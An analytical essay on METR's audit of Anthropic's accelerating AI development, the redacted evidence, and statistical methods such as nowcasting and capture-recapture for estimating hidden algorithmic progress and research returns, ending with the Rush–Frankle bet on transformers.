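METR lists reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration. The index favors tasks that are easy to check, on which reinforcement learning works well, and Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If that growth was 20% below normal, the later rate would be about 1.5 times the normal rate, rather than 1.9 times. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further shortly before the audit and the index has sometimes understated changes in the models' practical effects.

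### What the unreleased models added

In his discussion of the audit, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's newer internal models continue the faster trend. He thinks this rules out the argument that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise improved at its old rate, which someone who looked only at released models could still make.

METR called three of them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR also had data on an unreleased model from 2022, so its record began before Anthropic's first public products.

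| Estimate of Anthropic's acceleration | Factor |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's calculation, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes the newer models. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in either number. The internal models mattered more because they helped distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump.

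They may also provide a real example of a growing publication lag. A visible rate of 1.7 and a true rate of 1.9 would mean that the delay between training and release grew by about five weeks over a year. The difference may have other causes, but even a small extra delay can hide part of an acceleration.

On the day of the audit, METR also published a review of a section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. After seeing both the public and private versions, METR concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL. A company's silence or caution can therefore make progress look slower than it is, even when the company is known for warning that progress is fast.

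### Credit for the acceleration

METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though Infobae notes that METR considers the number very uncertain. If the number is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the growth rate, and without it Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

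Employees gave much larger figures. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for chips to run an experiment.

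The 80% estimate concerns who or what did the research, not what the research changed. Help from AI assistants would count toward it whether they helped Anthropic design a new kind of layer, clean its training text or fix faults in its training software. METR's public findings do not divide the gains between architecture and other improvements, so even a precise figure for AI's contribution would not settle whether architecture has stagnated.

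METR, which had access to internal records of algorithmic efficiency, saw no evidence of important limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments or data over the next 12 months. This counts against fishing out, at least against the view that software research as a whole is close to exhausted. But METR changed its mind several times about these possible limits as more information arrived, and it has little confidence in its conclusion.

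Faster progress also does not necessarily mean a high r, because AI assistance adds to research input too. If it raised the growth rates of efficiency and research input in the same proportion, r would not change. Estimating r requires knowing how much research the AI systems contributed, and the employees' answers are too unreliable for that.

### What Anthropic redacted, and why

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose that they depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

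Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. But he said that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would expose commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the dangers METR was worried about.

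His statement is good evidence that Anthropic knows of unpublished methods or facts that it believes would help competitors, since a company with only larger budgets and well-known techniques would have less to hide. The statement is not good evidence of a new architecture, because a roadmap could consist of a way to choose reinforcement-learning tasks, a recipe for training data, a way of organizing AI assistants, or a list of failed experiments. Anthropic would have the same two reasons for withholding any of these.

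Nathan Calvin, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that the unredacted report contains Anthropic's equivalents of OpenAI's perplexity scores. He has no private information, but METR's list of evidence includes historical data on the strength of Anthropic's models in pretraining. Mowshowitz suggests that securities law may have stopped Anthropic from publishing such figures, since it had recently sold shares to the public and faced restrictions until 14 December. McCandlish had promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace of progress.

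Full access might not settle the question either. METR writes in the translated opening of the report, republished by uncutnews.ch, that much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Companies often change the data, architecture, optimizer and amount of compute together in large training runs. Unless they also train versions that differ in only one respect, their own staff may not know how much of the improvement came from the architecture.

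## How analysts can correct for what they cannot see

An outside analyst can estimate how much missing information might change a conclusion, even when they cannot recover that information, as with the material Anthropic redacted from METR's report. The six steps below turn a public record into a range of possible answers. Each step depends on an assumption that may be false for AI laboratories. The numbers in the worked examples are invented unless the text names a source.

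### Step 1: State what is said to have stalled

Someone who writes that progress has stalled may mean architecture, pretraining efficiency or software as a whole, and these can move in opposite directions. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt lists architecture, optimizers and the balance between model size and training text among the changes that lower a model's loss. Reinforcement learning, longer context windows and better scaffolding (software that connects a model to tools and organizes its work) can make a model more useful without lowering its loss.

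Greenblatt guessed in May 2025 that algorithms were improving about 4.5-fold a year on practical tasks such as autonomous software engineering. He thought the gain in loss had recently fallen somewhat below Epoch AI's estimate of threefold, partly because laboratories had moved their effort elsewhere. If he was right, pretraining efficiency was slowing while software as a whole kept improving quickly. The same thing happens in this invented laboratory:

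| Source of gain | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| Training text | 1.5-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Pretraining efficiency (architecture × text) | 1.8-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6-fold | 2.2-fold |
| All software | 2.9-fold | 3.4-fold |

The gain from architecture halves, from 20% to 10%, in a year when software as a whole speeds up.

The table assumes that separate gains multiply, an assumption that exaggerated the total in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. An analyst also has to decide whether data counts as software progress. Greenblatt would count better filtering code but not large purchases of data or hand-built environments, because a company can keep accumulating those by spending money and they do not reduce to a few ideas.

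### Step 2: Date ideas by first use

A publication date records when a laboratory chose to disclose an idea, which may be years after it first used the idea. Suppose laboratories first used four ideas in 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2024, then published the earliest in 2022 and the other three in 2025. An analyst counting by publication date would think 2025 was unusually inventive, even though laboratories had started using one new idea a year from 2021 to 2024.

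Outsiders seldom know exactly when a lab first used a technique, but they can often work out the latest possible date. If the leaks about GPT-4 were right, OpenAI was using a mixture of experts by August 2022, when it finished training the model, though the public only heard about it the following summer. An analyst can record the date as "no later than August 2022" and check whether the conclusion changes if the true date is a year earlier.

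Analysts should count inventions and adoptions separately. Google researchers described looped transformers in 2018, so if GPT-6 Astra loops its layers, OpenAI adopted an old idea in 2026. That would be evidence of change in frontier models but not of a new discovery. Counting the two separately assumes that laboratories date their ideas honestly.

When analysts date ideas by first use, the count for each year keeps growing for years afterward as old ideas become public, so the most recent years always look less productive than they were. A count by publication date avoids this problem because it is complete when the year ends.

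### Step 3: Correct recent years for reporting delay

Epidemiologists have the same problem. Someone who falls ill on Monday may not appear in the official figures until the following week, so cases can seem to fall in the most recent days even when they are steady. Johnson, Tang and colleagues correct for this with the chain-ladder method in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (2026). They arrange cases in a table with a row for each date of illness and a column for each length of delay. They use the complete or nearly complete rows to estimate what share of cases has been reported after each delay. They then estimate the total for a recent date by dividing the number of cases reported so far by the share that should have been reported by now.

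The same calculation works for ideas. Suppose that 40% of a year's architectural ideas have usually become public one year after first use, 70% after two years and 90% after three. At the end of 2026 an analyst has these counts:

| Year of first use | Ideas public so far | Share expected to be public | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9 | 90% | 10 |
| 2024 | 7 | 70% | 10 |
| 2025 | 4 | 40% | 10 |

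The raw count falls by more than half in two years, yet the estimated rate of invention is constant.

With so few ideas, chance can greatly affect the estimate. If a year produces ten ideas and each has a 40% chance of becoming public within a year, the count will fall between two and six about 90% of the time. Dividing that count by 0.4 gives an estimate between 5 and 15, even though the analyst knows the correct share. Epidemiologists also have far more history to draw on. By default, Johnson and colleagues use a history three times as long as the longest delay. If the slowest ideas take four years to become public, that would mean twelve years of records, but the transformer is only nine years old.

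*Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* (McGough, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) criticizes many such methods for ignoring the link between past and future cases. Using that link makes sense for a disease, because today's patients infect tomorrow's. Analysts who want to know whether invention has stalled should be wary of doing the same, because pulling this year's estimate toward last year's will hide some of the change they are looking for.

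The basic method assumes that the pattern of delays is constant, so it fails if laboratories have become slower to publish. If laboratories still have ten ideas a year, but the share made public within a year has fallen from 40% to 20%, an analyst would count two ideas from 2025, divide by the old 40%, and get five. The analyst would wrongly report that invention had halved. Some models, including the one in *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number*, let the delay vary over time. But their estimates of the change depend on reports that have already arrived, and a new embargo holds back the papers needed to estimate its length.

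The method cannot count ideas that are never made public. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* sets a maximum delay because the total would otherwise be impossible to determine from the data. This is reasonable for a disease that doctors must report, but a laboratory can keep an idea secret indefinitely. The shares of 40%, 70% and 90% describe only ideas that eventually become public, and if half of all ideas never do, every estimate in the table should be 20.

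An analyst can handle both failures by replacing the single share with a range. If 20% to 40% of the ideas that eventually become public do so within a year, and up to half of all ideas never become public, the four public ideas of 2025 imply a total of 10 to 40. That range is consistent with either a constant rate of invention or a fourfold increase.

### Step 4: Estimate unseen ideas from two lists

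Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then catching a second batch. The smaller the share of marked fish in the second batch, the larger the estimated population. This method, called capture–recapture, works even if some fish are never caught, so it can help estimate how many ideas exist when nobody plans to publish some of them. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* applied it to medical research papers, which is quite close to counting ideas.

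Suppose outsiders know of 8 ideas that closed laboratories used in some period and 12 that open laboratories used, with 6 ideas on both lists. The closed list contains half of the open list's ideas. If it also contains half of all ideas, the total is 8 × 12 / 6, or 16. The two lists together contain 14 different ideas, so 2 are unseen. Chapman's version of the formula adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, which gives 9 × 13 / 7 − 1, or about 15.7. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* used this version to estimate the number of missing cases of disease.

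The calculation assumes that appearing on one list does not make an idea more likely to appear on the other. This is false for AI, because closed laboratories read the papers of open ones. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) calls such cases "precaptured" and compares them to fish that a researcher moves from the first net to the second. Those fish provide no information about how many remain in the lake.

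Copying makes the estimate too low. Suppose closed laboratories took three of the six shared ideas from open papers and would not otherwise have found them. They then found only 5 ideas independently, 3 of which are also on the open list. The estimated total becomes 5 × 12 / 3 = 20, with 6 ideas unseen instead of 2. If they copied five of the six, the estimated total rises to 36, with 22 unseen. If they copied all six, the formula gives no finite answer.

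Other connections between the lists have the same effect. Easy ideas are likely to occur to everyone, and outsiders recognize a method in a closed model more readily if somebody has already published it. As *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains, positive dependence between two lists leads to an underestimate, and negative dependence leads to an overestimate. Some negative dependence could arise if closed laboratories concentrate on ideas that need enormous training runs and open ones on ideas that save memory. But the count would still miss ideas that closed laboratories can keep off both lists.

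The French review recommends using at least three sources so that researchers can check how the sources depend on one another, but even this may not be enough. Jones and colleagues estimated the number of people with a drug problem in England from records of treatment, arrests and probation, which together named about 193,000 people. Four statistical models fitted the records perfectly but gave totals between 288,000 and 927,000. The standard rule for choosing a model selected the highest figure, which experts considered infeasible. Choosing between the models required knowing how agencies referred people to one another. The equivalent for AI is knowing who learned each idea from whom.

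An analyst must also decide when two methods count as the same idea. OpenAI's attention sink in gpt-oss, for example, uses a learned number where an earlier proposal used a constant. If the analyst counts one such pair as two ideas, the overlap in the first example falls from 6 to 5, and the estimated number of unseen ideas rises from 2 to about 4. Capture–recapture is therefore more useful for showing how much the estimate depends on these judgments than for estimating the total.

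### Step 5: Carry the range into r

If efficiency and research input have both grown at steady rates for long enough, an analyst can estimate the returns parameter, r, by dividing the logarithm of efficiency's annual growth factor by the logarithm of research input's annual growth factor.

Suppose research input doubles every year. In the earlier example, where the publication lag grew by half a year every year, true efficiency tripled annually while visible efficiency grew 1.7-fold. The true rate gives an r of ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6, and the visible rate gives about 0.8. Secrecy alone can therefore move an estimate of r from above 1 to below it.

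If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, progress speeds up under one of the two values and slows down under the other. Each doubling of cumulative research requires twice as much work as the one before. If each doubling triples efficiency, the same chips can then run three times as many automated researchers, so if the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 8 months and about 5. If each doubling raises efficiency only 1.7-fold, the three doublings take 12, 14 and 17 months.

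With r fixed at 1.6, an infinite number of doublings would fit into three years. No real process can do this, so either r would eventually have to fall or something else would have to limit progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

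Tadepalli replaces the strong assumption of full automation with a condition on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. He argues that cheaper automated researchers cannot sustain an acceleration if humans must still do some of the work at human speed. Progress in the range of tasks AI can do must therefore also have a return above 1. He estimates that return at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, against 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. A runaway occurs in 49% of his simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

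Another assumption is that researchers can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if researchers cannot do this, adding more automated researchers eventually stops helping. Progress would then become explosive only if past discoveries made later ones so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers would have caused an explosion. In that case, an r of 1.6 would not be enough for an explosion.

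Laboratories also hide what they put into research, which lowers r and can cancel the effect of hidden results. The table shows r for two rates of efficiency growth and three rates of growth in research input:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Input grows 2-fold | Input grows 3-fold | Input grows 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

An outsider who sees efficiency growing 1.7-fold and research input growing twofold calculates an r of 0.8. Suppose efficiency is actually growing threefold and research input fourfold, because the laboratory runs many AI agents and experiments that it does not report. The true r is also 0.8. The outsider's two errors cancel out, so correcting only the efficiency figure would make the estimate of r less accurate.

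Growth in training compute can be another hidden input. Epoch AI points out that existing models of a runaway leave out methods whose benefits increase with the size of the training run. If half of a threefold yearly gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from using old methods on more chips, research itself would account for only about 1.7-fold, and r would again be 0.8. The other half would not be available in a runaway with a fixed number of chips.

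Estimates of r vary widely. If research input grows 2.4-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, Anson Ho's guess that efficiency grows tenfold a year gives an r of about 2.6. According to Epoch AI, extrapolating the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues to 10²³ operations gives efficiency growth of about 2.2-fold a year, which implies an r of about 0.9 at the same input growth. The two efficiency figures measure partly different things, and Ho's includes post-training. An analyst should publish the whole range and state how efficiency is defined at each end.

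Before using counts of ideas in this calculation, the analyst must decide how much each idea raises efficiency. Suppose the 14 known ideas from the previous step were developed over two years, each raises efficiency by 5%, and research input doubles yearly. Then r is about 0.5, or about 1.3 with the 36 ideas implied by heavy copying. Both figures cover only architecture, whereas r should also include improvements in data and training.

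### Step 6: Say which disclosure would change the estimate

A range is more useful if its author also names the fact that would narrow it. For pretraining efficiency, the most valuable disclosure would be a model's loss and the compute used to train it. OpenAI has published losses without compute, and one reading of its plot puts GPT-5.2's loss close to that of GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. If GPT-5.2's base model took a fifth of GPT-4's compute, efficiency on that test grew about 1.7-fold a year over three years, and if it took one twenty-seventh, efficiency grew threefold a year. For any assumed growth in research input, the compute figure could determine whether the estimate is above or below 1.

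Compute figures would not isolate the effect of architecture, because the two models also learned from different data. Isolating it requires ablations, experiments in which researchers change one part of a model and keep the rest the same. A trusted auditor could train versions of a company's current model at three sizes, using the public layer design of 2020 in place of the company's own. Suppose that, from the smallest size to the largest, the old layers needed 1.3, 1.6 and 2 times as much compute as the current ones to reach the same loss. The company could let the auditor publish these ratios without describing the current layers. Outsiders would learn that the architecture had improved and that the benefit grew with scale.

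Such a test would still favor the new design if the company had tuned its training settings for that design, so the auditor would have to tune both versions. The auditor would also have to measure the resources needed to run the models, since a change like DeepSeek's compressed cache saves little in training. Epoch AI calls for ablations at larger scales than outsiders have managed. No other disclosure would help as much in judging the claim that architecture has stalled.

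Estimating r would require companies to report their inputs as well. Chan and colleagues want them to disclose how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for AI systems that do research. They also propose that governments consider requiring standardized reports on gains in algorithmic efficiency and placing independent auditors inside some companies, citing nuclear regulation as a model. Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are among the paper's 22 authors, so at least some senior people at these companies think such reporting is reasonable.

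Delayed publication would most improve the methods in steps 3 and 4. A laboratory could wait three years, then list every architectural method it had adopted in a given year, with the date of first use, the measured gain and the number of failed experiments. If the list for 2023 contained 20 methods and 12 were already public, the disclosure share would be 60%. A list for 2024 would show whether that share had fallen. Analysts could use the failure counts to test directly for fishing out. But the lists would arrive too late to answer questions about the current year.

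### The Rush–Frankle wager

A bet between two researchers depends on some of these missing facts. Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech that transformers would still dominate on 1 January 2027. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" holds the best results on most natural language processing benchmarks on that date.

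Rush had taken his side partly because of S4, an early state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. About 1,500 days before the deadline, he said in an interview, Stanford's *Podcast episode*, that he expected to lose. He argued that companies planning large training runs have to be conservative, and that chip designers would build hardware to suit the transformer, making alternatives harder to try. If he was right, a win for Frankle would show that nothing had replaced the transformer at the frontier, but someone might still have found a better architecture. Forecasters largely shared Rush's expectation. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) showed a probability of 98%, though from only 19 forecasters.

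Closed models now achieve most of the best results, so whoever settles the bet needs to know something about their design. They also need a definition of "Transformer-like". A commenter on Manifold reported that Rush thinks a mixture of experts counts as Transformer-like if its experts are transformers. When asked in the interview about diffusion models, which refine a whole output in repeated steps, Rush said he would have to talk to Frankle.

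Another prediction-market question, *Will the first AGI be a transformer*, has a more exact rule. A model counts as a transformer if it passes information between tokens mainly through attention layers, including linear ones. It does not count if it mainly uses recurrence, convolution or state-space layers for this. A looped transformer would count, because its recurrence repeats layers on the same token, and those layers still use attention to pass information between tokens. Under this rule, Frankle would get credit for Astra whether or not it loops its layers, so nobody would have to find out.

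Without such a rule, the outcome of a dispute over Astra could depend on a fact that OpenAI has not clearly confirmed or denied. Kimi Linear would also be a borderline case if it led the benchmarks, because its linear layers update a matrix with each token and so could be classified as a recurrent network.

No rule can help if a company has secretly replaced attention with something else in its best model. The two researchers could ask each leading company whether attention still does most of the mixing between tokens. A company could answer yes and tell its rivals almost nothing, but answering no would reveal that an alternative works at the largest scale, so a company whose answer would win Rush the bet has the most reason to withhold it.
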